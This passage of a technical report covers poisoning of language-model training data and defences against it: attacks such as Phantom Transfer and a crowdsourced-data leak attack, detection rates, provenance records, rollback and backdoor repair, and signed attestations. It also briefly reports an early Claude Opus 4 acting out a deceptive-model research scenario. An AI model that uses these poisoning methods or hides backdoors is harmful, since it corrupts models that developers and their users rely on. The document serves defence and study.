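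Phantom Transfer requires much more control over a dataset than a backdoor does. Most of the datasets tested were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned items rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 items in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. A contractor who writes 250 items out of a million could not use this attack, but a vendor that generates a whole dataset could, as could an intruder who changed the instructions for the vendor's model. The items looked harmless to the researchers, who did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

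*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an attack that gives a single contributor a better chance of success. The attack is meant to make a model reveal other contributors' data. The attacker submits an ordinary mathematics question with its answer, then a second exchange in which a user asks for a question on that topic and the assistant replies with the same question. A model trained on such pairs becomes more likely to recite training questions when somebody names a topic.

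An attacker who added 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 honest ones could recover 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.38% without them. The effect was similar with honest datasets of other sizes. A weaker version of the attack worked even when the attacker could only chat with the provider's model, which wrote all the replies. A developer that trains on its users' conversations therefore has untrusted contributors even if it buys no data.

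Furukawa and Oprea tried to find 100 poisoned examples with three anomaly detectors, each in three configurations, and with a language model that judged quality. They write that most of these ten configurations found none, but their results table shows this for only five. The best one found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The requests for questions follow a template, so a reviewer who knew the attack could search for that template. Sorting the data by contributor would probably help a reviewer who didn't know the attack, because one account would have submitted a series of these requests.

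Both studies suggest that a buyer needs evidence about who or what produced an item, as well as the item itself. In *Phantom Transfer*, the clean and poisoned datasets came from the same teacher model, so the label "generated by Gemma-3" would be accurate for both. The buyer also needs the exact model version, the full instructions and the name of whoever ran it. These details help only if the vendor records them accurately. A developer with enough computing power can avoid relying on the vendor's record by buying only the prompts and generating the answers itself.

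### How many items to inspect

Suppose a vendor delivers a million items, 250 of which are bad, and the buyer reads a random sample of $n$. If reviewers recognise a fraction $q$ of the bad items they see, the chance of finding at least one is about

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{250\,q}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

Perfect reviewers ($q = 1$) who check a sample of 1,000 have a 22% chance of finding a bad item. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 12,000. If there are only 50 bad items, which may be enough to do harm in fine-tuning, a 95% chance requires about 60,000.

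It is generous to assume that reviewers would recognize every bad item they saw. If they caught only 39%, as Furukawa and Oprea's best detector did, the sample for 250 bad items would have to grow from 12,000 to about 31,000. Running that detector over the whole delivery would not be much easier, because it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean examples in the experiment. At that rate, it would flag about 13,000 clean items in a million, along with fewer than 100 bad ones. A larger sample would hardly help against *Phantom Transfer*, because the filters flagged clean data about as often as poisoned data.

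Knowing who contributed each item makes sampling more efficient. Suppose 4,000 people wrote 250 items each, and all 250 of one person's items are bad while everyone else's are good. A competent reviewer who reads one item from each person will find that contributor within 4,000 items, while a random sample of 4,000 has only a 63% chance of including a bad item. Contributor records also let the reviewer remove all 250 bad items after finding one, instead of removing only the one found.

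Reading one item per account loses its advantage over random sampling if the attacker controls many accounts, so duplicate accounts are a security problem as well as a payroll problem. If 25 accounts each contain ten bad items, reading one item per account has a 64% chance of finding at least one, about the same as random sampling.

### An order for the checks

The vendor should start with worker identity. It can verify each person at sign-up, repeat the check at unannounced times because accounts change hands, and look for accounts that share a device or bank details. These checks can put workers' personal data at risk. The data reportedly stolen from Mercor included identity documents and interview videos, so a vendor should delete such material once it is no longer needed. The buyer usually needs only a stable code for each contributor, not a name.

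The submission software should sign every item with the contributor's account key, which exposes later changes by an intruder or a subcontractor. For generated data, the person who ran the model should sign the instructions together with the output. A signature cannot show that a contributor wrote the text without a chatbot, and anyone who buys an account may also get its key.

Third, the vendor mixes in hidden test tasks with known answers and checks each worker's responses against them. Someone who gets half of these tasks wrong has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row. This check would catch much of the spam in Scale's programme, but a saboteur who does honest work on nearly every task will pass.

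Giving some tasks to two unconnected contributors can catch errors that test items miss. If a tenth of all tasks go to a second person, about 25 of 250 bad items can be compared with an honest answer to the same task. The method suits labels and graded answers. It is less suited to open-ended work such as legal memos, because two honest lawyers may write quite different memos on the same case. It also fails against the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, since an honest contributor would also answer 59 degrees.

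The buyer should then hash the delivery and quarantine it for a while. Mercor's breach became public within about a week of the LiteLLM attack, so a customer that waited a month would have heard of it before training on that week's deliveries. The drawback of waiting is that purchased tasks lose value as models improve.

A small trial run comes after quarantine because it uses computing power. The developer fine-tunes one model with the new batch and another without it, then compares them. Benchmark scores are not enough, since Furukawa and Oprea's poison changed ordinary performance very little. A more direct test would be to ask the trial model for questions on various topics and check whether it recites the training data.

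Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, and a second model flagged something odd in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned from clean models in either case. The Phantom Transfer attack also tended to affect larger models more, so a trial on a small model could miss it.

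### Terms to agree before delivery

A buyer can demand most of these checks only if the contract provides for them. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, propose terms for manufacturers buying AI systems, and several would suit a data purchase. The vendor would supply a provenance package that includes its protections against data tampering, and update it after any material change. It would also have to report data integrity problems and allow an audit if faulty records contributed to a failure. The lawyers also suggest including a bill of materials, which lists the system's components and datasets.

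The same article recommends passing these duties down to subcontractors, including labelling firms. Otherwise a developer could have the right to audit Scale, for example, but not the platform or agency that hired the workers. If a vendor refuses to disclose its methods, the lawyers suggest an independent security review or placing the records in escrow. They also warn that a vendor's own statements may not be enough for a forensic investigation.

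A data contract should also include a right of recall. If the vendor discovers a sold account or a break-in, it would have to list every affected item it has delivered and tell every customer that received any of them. Developers that buy the same non-exclusive environment share an interest in this term, though they may not know who the other customers are.

Some sellers cannot accept all these terms. A forum's owner cannot practically verify users who posted ten years ago, but it can supply a stable code for each account, the date the account opened and the edit history of each post. The buyer can then treat the posts as it would other public text and look for unusual groups of accounts before training.

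## Tracing a document through the pipeline and recalling it

A vendor can list the items affected by a break-in only if it knows where each one went, and developers have the same problem with web pages. Suppose someone reports, a year after a model's release, that the comment under the brake article, with its rare phrase and gibberish, also appears on hundreds of other sites. The developer must find out whether those pages got through the pipeline, which models trained on them and at which step, and then decide what to do about those models.

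Tracing a document through the pipeline depends on lineage, the record of every step that turned the document into training tokens. Nobody can trace it from the finished model alone, and the developer has to write most of the record while the steps are running. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out that a software company can regenerate lost build records by rebuilding the program. Repeating a training run, however, normally produces a different model, because processors vary slightly in how they schedule and round calculations.

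### What to record for each document

The developer needs to be able to go from a web address to the training steps that used it, and from a suspicious step back to its web pages. A record for the brake article might look like this:

| Field | Example | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | A number that nobody changes or reuses | 16 |
| Source address | cyclingclub.example/brake-repair | 100 |
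| Fetch time | 14 March 2025, 02:11 UTC | 8 |
| Place in the stored crawl | Archive file 48,213, position 91,004,772 | 12 |
| Hash of the raw page | 9f3c… | 32 |
| Hash after text extraction | 41ab… | 32 |
| Hash of the final text | d07e… | 32 |
| Pipeline version | Entry 17 in a list of code versions and settings | 4 |
| Filter scores | English 0.97, quality 0.62, four others | 24 |
| Duplicate group and surviving copy | Group 5,518,204; this copy survived | 24 |
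| Shard and position | Shard 3,107, document 88,416 | 12 |
| Mixing weight | Two readings, on average | 4 |
| **Total** | | **300** |

Builders divide a corpus into large files called shards. At 300 bytes each, records for 10 billion documents take 3 terabytes before compression. The text would take roughly 34 terabytes if the documents were as long as Dolma 3's web pages, so the records would add less than a tenth to the storage needed.

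The builder should also keep records of the copies that deduplication discarded, because a reported address may belong to a discarded copy while a near-identical page from another site went into training. At Dolma 3's removal rates, keeping these records would nearly quadruple the total, to about 12 terabytes.

The hashes help locate a change. If the stored raw page still matches its hash but the same extraction code now extracts different text from it, something went wrong after the crawl.

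The order of the training batches belongs in a separate log, because a model may train on the same document several times. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a log with a 32-byte entry for each small batch, containing the step number, random seed and learning rate, plus a list of the examples in order. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log and list took 4.1 megabytes for 20,256 examples, or about 200 bytes each. At that rate, 10 billion examples would need 2 terabytes. The list of identifiers takes up most of that space, and a more compact format could shrink it.

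Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, calculates the shuffled position of each block of data from a formula instead of storing the order, according to its *Marin 32B Retrospective*. The formula is reversible, so a developer could in principle work out when the model read a given block, but would need the formula's settings, the exact dataset version and the date of every change to the mixture. Marin, for example, added a new source of Python code partway through its final stage.

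### Tools for versions and tools for lineage

Most existing tools keep track of files or tables, and some only describe how data moved.

| Tool | What it keeps track of | Use at corpus scale |
|---|---|---|
| DVC | Files, through small pointer files stored in Git | Practical if each file is a large shard |
| lakeFS | Everything in a storage system, with commits and branches as in Git | Can pin all the shards of a release together |
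| Hugging Face revisions | The files in one dataset repository | Hosts FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens |
| Iceberg, Delta Lake | Tables, with their earlier states | Designed for tables of many terabytes or more |
| OpenLineage | Which job read and wrote which dataset | Small, because it describes jobs and not documents |
| W3C PROV | Relations between things, activities and people | Can describe single documents, but at length |

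Cesarano and Monperrus give DVC and lakeFS as examples of dataset versioning tools, but no figures for the largest dataset either has handled. A commit in either tool is a fixed reference to one state of the data, so a team can record exactly which data a training run used while other people keep editing the dataset. On Hugging Face, users get the same protection by requesting a particular commit instead of the latest version.

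The developer also needs a searchable table of document records to find which documents in a pinned shard came from the cycling club. A table format that keeps history suits these records because the developer can query them as they stood on the day training began. Routine clean-up deletes old states, so the developer has to turn it off or at least exempt the states that a model depends on.

OpenLineage is a common format in which jobs report their inputs and outputs as they run. It would show that a filtering job read one group of shards and wrote another. PROV, a web standard from 2013, can express the history of a single page, such as which program made a text from which earlier text. If five processing steps each needed three statements of 100 bytes, the records for 10 billion documents would take 15 terabytes. It makes more sense to keep compact records and convert them to PROV only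 for the few documents an investigator asks about.

### Where the trail breaks

Text extraction joins an article and its comments into one document, so the record lists the cycling club as the source of the stranger's gibberish. A developer who searches for everything by that commenter will find nothing. The extraction program could store where each comment begins and ends, along with the user name if the page shows one, but every later step that deletes lines would have to update those positions.

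Rewriting a document breaks the trace more completely. A paraphrase has a new hash and may share few phrases with its source, so the builder has to record the source document's identifier, the version of the model that rewrote it and the instructions the model was given. Otherwise, recalling a poisoned page leaves its paraphrases in the corpus. Those paraphrases can still carry the poisoned content, since most of the claims that Graf and colleagues planted about companies survived paraphrasing.

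Training programs also pack documents together, usually by joining texts end to end and cutting the result into sequences of equal length, which was 4,096 tokens for Marin. One sequence would hold about five documents of the average length in Dolma 3. Marin's program typically processed 8,192 sequences per step, so even a developer who has identified the right step may have about 40,000 documents to examine.

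Packing makes it harder to define "the same run without this page". If the developer deletes the page and repacks the rest, every later document shifts position. Abdullah X instead keeps the page's place in the sequence, fills it with dummy text and gives that text no weight in training. On a 160-million-parameter model, repacking and using dummy text led to different final weights, even though both used the same remaining examples.

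Lineage is hardest to follow when one model trains on another's output or when developers merge several models. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the resulting model inherits from every parent, and that current tracking tools record these relations only partially. When Stanford researchers found abuse material in LAION-5B, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, a preference passed through generated answers that never mentioned its target. A text search cannot find such data, but a record showing that a compromised model wrote it would identify it.

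OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that spread in a similar way. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The company found that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". A reward for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit spread to answers without the setting. OpenAI later found many uses of the word in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. Its account suggests that reusing model-written answers as training data can reinforce such habits. A lineage record covering only documents would have missed the reward that started this one.

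### Searching from the model's output back to the corpus

An investigator who has a strange output but no suspect page can search the corpus for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. The system searches all their training data, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

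OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the list. For each word in a model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the passages made of the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by their similarity to the conversation. The process takes an average of 4.5 seconds for answers of about 460 tokens, on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of disk.

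The same kind of index is even more useful once the developer has a suspicious phrase to search for, because it can count and retrieve every exact copy. OLMoTrace's display would not be enough for a recall, since it shows only ten randomly chosen documents when a passage occurs more than ten times.

A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from that document or that removing the document would change the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against treating their results as causes. A language model rated 63.3% of the top results as relevant, but a relevant document may still have had no influence.

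Failing to find a match is also weak evidence. The gibberish a backdoor produces may never have appeared in the corpus, and the secret response in *Winter Soldier* did not appear there. Small edits can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share.

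Influence methods try to estimate directly how much each training example changed a particular output. *TRAK* (2023) applied one to a fine-tuned language model to look for the training examples behind particular facts. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, the classical approach, unworkable for trillions of tokens. A developer could still use text search to narrow the corpus to a few thousand suspect examples, then rank them with an influence method. As a controlled test, the developer could then train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the suspect examples and one without.

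### Finding the copies and the first exposure

In the brake article case, the developer should first stop new training runs from reading the affected shards and preserve the originals as evidence. The developer can then use the reported address to find the document's record, and use the record to find its duplicates. Searching for the rare phrase also finds pages that have only that phrase in common with the article. If the builder kept the 112 MinHash numbers computed for each document during deduplication, a program can look for near copies without processing the whole corpus again. At four bytes per number, storing them for 10 billion documents takes 4.5 terabytes.

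For each result, the developer must also search for rewritten versions and for questions that a model generated from it. The developer then lists every training run that used an affected dataset version, every model fine-tuned from those runs, and every dataset that contains those models' output.

The batch log shows when each model first trained on one of the pages. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model made during training, and a checkpoint from before then is free of that poison. For training to resume properly, the checkpoint must include the optimiser's state, the running averages that determine the size of each update.

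Unfortunately, pages from a web crawl are usually scattered throughout a run. If $m$ poisoned documents land at random in a run that reads each document once, the expected share of the run after the first exposure is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

This is 50% for one document, 95.2% for 20 and 99.6% for 250. Rolling back to before the first of 250 scattered documents is therefore almost the same as starting again.

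In Abdullah X's experiments, removing 203 examples that all appeared late in a run required repeating 40.8% of it, whereas removing a random 5% required repeating all of it. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The replay did produce the intended model, matching every parameter of a separate reference run bit for bit. But each experiment used a single GPU and controlled sources of randomness that larger training systems often do not, so a large developer should expect at best a similar model, not an identical one.

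A developer might accept a later checkpoint that was trained on only some of the poison. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the training run, the model has trained on about 100 of them after 40% of the run. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so removing the remaining 150 and repeating the last 60% of the run might be enough. This is risky because the threshold may be lower for a different model or attack.

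### Choosing between rollback, retraining and repair

Marin's rollback after accidental data contamination is the best documented. During the last stage of training a 32-billion-parameter model, the team saw an oddly low score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of the training data bundles contained the test questions. The team had already changed its code to drop that file, but the cluster was still using a cached copy of the old dataset. The questions were formatted differently from the standard test, which may explain why training on them lowered the score.

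The bundle had entered the mixture at step 160,000, so the team restarted there and repeated 32,000 steps, or 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the 6.4 trillion used to train the final model. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, but the team had also replaced the mathematics data and fixed a poor shuffling method, so the gain does not measure the effect of the contamination alone. Comparing the hashes of the loaded files with those of the approved release would have caught the stale copy before training.

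Complete retraining costs much more. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) cites about 1.7 million hours on Nvidia A100 processors for training Llama 2 70B, or $3.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, so Marin's repeated stage was equivalent to about 420,000 A100 hours, although Marin used Google's processors. Frontier models need far more computing power than either.

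Targeted repair takes fewer resources, and Anthropic used it on a problem that began in pretraining. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that an early version sometimes acted as if it were in a fictional scenario from the company's research on deceptive models, and mentioned Jones Foods, an invented chicken company. Anthropic attributes this to about 150,000 published transcripts from that research, which had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction.

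Instead of restarting pretraining, Anthropic trained the model on prompts from the research paired with responses based on those of an older, unaffected model. This "largely—but not completely" removed the behaviour. The company also began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. These are distinctive markers that let model builders find and exclude the files. Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that research for this model, and it did not publish the cost of the repair.

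A backdoor is easier to repair if the recall has identified its trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes the trigger is known. It finds a pattern of internal activity associated with the backdoor and edits the model's weights to suppress it, while preserving related patterns that help the model refuse harmful requests. Continuing to train on clean text is a poor substitute, as Souly and colleagues showed with a language backdoor they planted. They also found that the same poison worked equally well at three different points in pretraining, so late exposure is no less serious.

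Repairing only part of a model can also fail. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), retraining only the layer that represents input words reduced the attack's success rate from 90.3% to just 86.6%. Retraining the blocks that process each word's representation was more promising. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that intervening as the model writes carried less risk of reducing its usefulness than changing the model to remove backdoors. This requires keeping a second model in memory, which doubles the computing overhead.

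If all the poison came from a source added late in training, rollback is usually the best choice. If it is scattered, the developer could repair the current model, block inputs that contain the known trigger, and leave the pages out of the next full training run. OpenAI handled its goblin problem similarly. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in its coding product. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data. A prompt instruction is a tolerable stopgap for goblins, but a backdoor that runs harmful commands would justify withdrawing the model until a repair passes testing.

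Testing should cover the known trigger, close variants of it, and ordinary performance. These tests cannot rule out another backdoor from the same attacker. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses models with several planted backdoors to study whether removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones.

### Recording the decision

The final record should list the affected documents and models, the checkpoint or repair the developer chose, the alternatives and their estimated cost, the test results, and who approved the decision. The developer should also add the documents' identifiers and hashes to a blocklist that every training run checks when it loads data, so that the documents cannot re-enter training through a cached copy. Abdullah X warns that a retained identifier can itself contain personal information. Random identifiers avoid this, but the source addresses in the document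 records may need separate protection.

None of these public cases involved a deliberate attack, and none has a full public account of the staff time and computing costs. A developer can measure its own with a drill. Somebody plants a few hundred harmless documents, including some paraphrases, in a small training run and later gives the response team a single address. The team tries to find the rest, identify the first exposure and repair the model. The person who planted the documents then counts how many the team missed.

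## Documentation, signed attestations and bills of materials

Lineage records let a developer investigate its own corpus, but someone who downloads a corpus usually gets only a written description with it, which may be wrong. Software companies had the same problem with programs they had not built, and engineers responded with signed statements that the recipient can check. These statements work much better for some parts of a training corpus than for others.

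### Written descriptions

The best-known form of dataset documentation is the datasheet, a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed for dataset creators. Its questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is for, and who distributes and maintains it. Data cards, which researchers at Google proposed, are structured summaries with a similar purpose.

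Documentation written for human readers is awkward for a training mixture with hundreds of sources, because somebody has to read the documents one at a time. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset in a file that programs can read, with fields for the licence, the structure of the records and a checksum for each file. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards with common fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. Common fields make descriptions easier to search and compare. But the checksum is the only field mentioned here that a recipient can verify by computation, and they have to trust whoever filled in the others.

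### How accurate the labels are

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked the licences of 1,858 datasets from 44 widely used fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence stated on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site linking papers to their code and data), and in the dataset's paper. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the results into four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial use only, academic use only, and no licence found. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

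The table compares each site's labels with the audit's. The last column is calculated from the audit's counts.

| Site | No licence shown | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit | Marked for commercial use, but restricted according to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% | 58 of 519 (11%) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% | 122 of 462 (26%) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% | 7 of 351 (2%) |

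The audit itself found no licence for 31% of the datasets. Most of the datasets without a licence label on each site therefore did have a licence elsewhere, including 894 of the 1,289 unlabelled datasets on Hugging Face.

The fourth column overstates how misleading the sites were, because it counts a blank as too permissive if the real licence was restrictive. The last column leaves out blanks, and there about a quarter of the datasets that Hugging Face marked for commercial use still had a licence that ruled it out. Some of these cases are debatable. The team treats OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competitors as a non-commercial licence, but the ban may not bind people who did not generate the output themselves.

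*A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), published in Nature Machine Intelligence, suggests that contributors often mistook a repository's code licence for a licence on its data. A signature wouldn't have prevented that, because the contributor would have attested to the wrong licence in good faith.

A dataset's licence is one of the simplest facts about it, and a wrong licence does not make the data dangerous. Facts that matter more for poisoning, such as where the text originally came from, are harder to recover. Volunteers had to read about 500 papers to find this out for these datasets. For 7% of the datasets, the source was a web scrape that the creators had not identified.

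Newer counts show little improvement. *Don't Trust the Label* (Hassan, 2026) cites a finding that 74.7% of Hugging Face datasets have no recognisable licence tag, though this covers the whole site and not just popular datasets. The paper also describes licence laundering, in which legal obligations disappear as one project builds on another. One text-embedding model, used by 1,656 applications on GitHub, has a permissive label that does not reflect the rights in its upstream sources.

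*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face have their training datasets listed in their metadata. For most of the others, users cannot tell which datasets to check.

### Making the claims checkable

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of graded requirements for preventing an intruder from altering a program between its source code and the finished download. SLSA's *Tracks* defines provenance as a description of who built something, by what process and from which inputs. The levels in SLSA's *Build* differ in how hard that description is to forge.

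Two other tools, in-toto and Sigstore, supply the signed records. With in-toto, each party signs a statement about the step it performed, and the project's owner publishes a policy naming who should perform each step and in what order. Comparing the statements with the policy reveals missing steps and unexpected signers. Sigstore ties each signature to an account the signer already has, such as a work login, and records it in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit without detection. Someone who steals an account can still produce a valid signature, but the account's owner can find it by monitoring the log.

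For a training corpus, the crawl corresponds to the source code, the curation pipeline to the build, and the finished corpus to the artefact. The table below shows roughly how SLSA's build levels would then work. Each row names who could still insert text into the corpus at that level, and the people named in the rows below it could do so too.

| Level | SLSA's requirement | What it would mean for a corpus | Who could still add text |
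|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A download with no record | Anyone who can write to the files |
| 1 | A record of how the build ran | The pipeline lists its inputs, code and settings | Anyone who can edit both the files and the record |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | A build service signs the list and the corpus's hash | Anyone who can interfere with a job while it runs |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Jobs cannot affect one another or reach the signing key | Authors of crawled pages; people authorised to change the pipeline |

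In plain words, an attestation for the corpus that contains the brake article might read:

> Example Lab's build service ran job 5,512 on 3 April 2025. The job read 90,000 archive files from the March 2025 crawl (Merkle root 5c1e…) and blocklist 12 (hash 0b77…). It ran version 8be2… of the curation code in software image 77d0…, with an English threshold of 0.65, quality classifier a3f9… and random seed 42. It wrote 3,200 shards (Merkle root e04b…). The signer is build@lab.example, and the public log entry is 48,210,377.

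*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the file format that Sigstore uses for signed attestations. The innermost part is an in-toto statement with the names and hashes of the files it covers. An envelope adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or key needed to check it. In the paper's tests, an attestation with a single hash was 558 bytes.

A developer who downloads this corpus would check it in four steps:

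1. Verify the signature and find the entry in the public log.
2. Confirm that the signer is the service Example Lab named in advance, since anyone can sign a similar statement with their own account.
3. Hash the downloaded shards and compare the root with e04b….
4. Obtain the crawl operator's own signed statement and confirm that its root is 5c1e….

If all four checks pass, nobody changed the archive files between the crawl and the build, or the shards after the build. The stranger's gibberish comment also passes, and the attestation accurately records that the pipeline let it through.

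### Where a corpus differs from software

SLSA version 1.2, announced in November (SLSA, 2025), adds a Source Track for threats to how source code is written, reviewed and managed. The track suits the filter code, thresholds and blocklists well, because a limited group of people can change them and a colleague can review each change. Such review is useful because a single blocklist edit can admit thousands of documents.

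A software project can name the person who committed each line and the person who approved it. Crawled pages have no equivalent record, so the attestation above can identify only the crawl, not the millions of people who wrote the text, which nobody reviewed before publication.

Publishers could narrow this gap by signing their own articles. Camera makers and news organisations already use the C2PA standard to attach signed origin records to pictures. If the cycling club signed its brake article in a similar way, the comment would fall outside the signed text, and a builder could treat the two differently. But the signature would help only if the builder already had a reason to trust the club.

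Software also has reproducible builds, in which an independent party compiles the same source code and should get an identical file. A different file reveals tampering even if the original signer was dishonest. Cesarano and Monperrus include preprocessing in the steps that give the same result each time, and propose verifying those steps by hash so that only training needs weaker evidence.

That is reasonable for fixed rules and exact deduplication, but some curation steps are less predictable. FineWeb keeps a random page from each group of near-duplicates, so a second run must use the same random seed and process the pages in the same order. A neural classifier may round its scores slightly differently on another processor, which can move a borderline document across the threshold. A language model that rewrites pages may produce different text on each run.

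Even small differences between runs matter, because changing a single document changes the root. If a repeat run disagrees with the original on one document in a million, a corpus of 10 billion documents would have 10,000 mismatches, among which an insider could hide 250 poisoned documents. The verifier should therefore compare individual document hashes as well as the roots. Most innocent differences should involve scores close to a threshold or a different choice among duplicates, neither of which would explain a document with no matching page in the crawl.

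A repeat run also needs a complete list of inputs, and even software projects often get this wrong. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) cites research that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. A curation job might download the newest blocklist each time it starts, even though its configuration file does not list one. The build service should record every file the job opens rather than copy the list from the configuration.

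### What exists and what it costs

A bill of materials lists what went into a product, not the steps that produced it. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, now have versions for AI. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes how these versions extend the inventory to models, datasets and configurations. SPDX 3.0 has a separate dataset profile. The G7 countries have proposed minimum contents for such lists. The tool kBs-aibom generates CycloneDX lists for running systems, including training jobs, and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers can see which entries rest only on somebody's word.

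A bill of materials usually treats a corpus as one component. If investigators find poison in one release of the corpus, every developer with an accurate bill of materials can quickly see which of its models used that release. Finding the poisoned documents still requires lineage records.

The Open Source Security Foundation runs a project that attaches signatures to finished models. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) point out in *Atlas* that these signatures cover a model's authenticity and integrity but not its full lineage, so a user can confirm who published the file without learning what data went into it. Adoption also seems low. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study of Hugging Face which found that provenance metadata was widely incomplete and rarely signed. There appears to be no public count of signed training corpora.

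Hashing takes too little computing time to be a good explanation for the low adoption. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing the 1.6-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, about 8.6 gigabytes, took at most 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, hashing 34 terabytes of text, about the size of a corpus with 10 billion documents, would take 29 hours. A hundred processes could finish in under 20 minutes if the storage could supply the data fast enough, and a corpus builder has to read all that text several times anyway.

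Rechecking hashes each time training loads a batch is more demanding. On two small datasets, authentication took 41% and 76% of the data-loading time on a CPU. *Sentry* moves this work to the GPU, which reduced those shares to 13% and 5%. The paper's headline speed-up of 269 times for models applies to SHA-3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly. With the more common SHA-256, the speed-up was between 1.1 and 30 times on the same hardware.

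*Sentry* can also handle a batch that mixes documents from several suppliers. It keeps a running hash for each supplier and combines document hashes by addition, so their order does not matter. After one pass through the data, it compares each supplier's total with that supplier's signature. Checking 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds. However, the text dataset in these tests had only about 40,000 examples, and nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for a web-scale corpus.

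Signatures may also have to stay trustworthy for longer than the corpus is in use. Dahme warns that someone could save today's signed records and forge new ones once quantum computers can break the usual signature methods. His design uses ML-DSA, a newer signature standard intended to resist quantum attacks. A dated entry in a public log also offers some protection, because a forger in 2040 could not easily add an entry dated 2025.

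### Proving what a model trained on

To support the claim that a model was trained only on a signed corpus, a developer needs evidence covering every step from the start of training to the released file. The starting weights must be random numbers from a disclosed seed, or the output of an earlier run with its own proof. The training program must read only the listed data. The released file must have the same hash as the program's output, because a few minutes of extra fine-tuning could add a backdoor.

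A checker can replay parts of the run, as in the OVIG design. Suppose a checker repeats a random 1% of the stretches between saved checkpoints. If a developer has secretly added 250 poisoned documents, each in a different stretch, the chance of repeating at least one affected stretch is

$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%$$

If the developer packs them all into ten stretches, the chance falls to about 10%. The checker must then tell the effect of the extra documents from ordinary rounding differences, which may be hard if there is only one short extra document in a batch of thousands.

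The test from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud that looks for signs of a recently seen example can help confirm that a listed document was in the training run. A checker cannot apply it to an unlisted document without the document's text.

Trusted hardware can monitor the whole run instead of a sample. Some processors can isolate a program's memory from the machine's operator, measure the code that starts there, and sign the measurement with a key that the operator cannot read. Spoczynski and colleagues built their *Atlas* prototype on such a feature in Intel processors. The prototype hashes everything that enters and leaves each stage, signs a record inside the protected area, and sends it to a version of Sigstore's public log. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a checker can trace the model back to the data.

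Spoczynski and colleagues report that *Atlas* added less than 8% to training time in every test, but describe their measurements as preliminary. They fine-tuned BERT (an early language model) and a search-ranking model with versions built on two-billion-parameter models, and left support for large distributed runs to future work. They also cite an experiment by Chrapek and colleagues that ran Llama 2 inside protected areas with less than 10% overhead. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors now offer similar protection, but Cesarano and Monperrus judge that this kind of attestation does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

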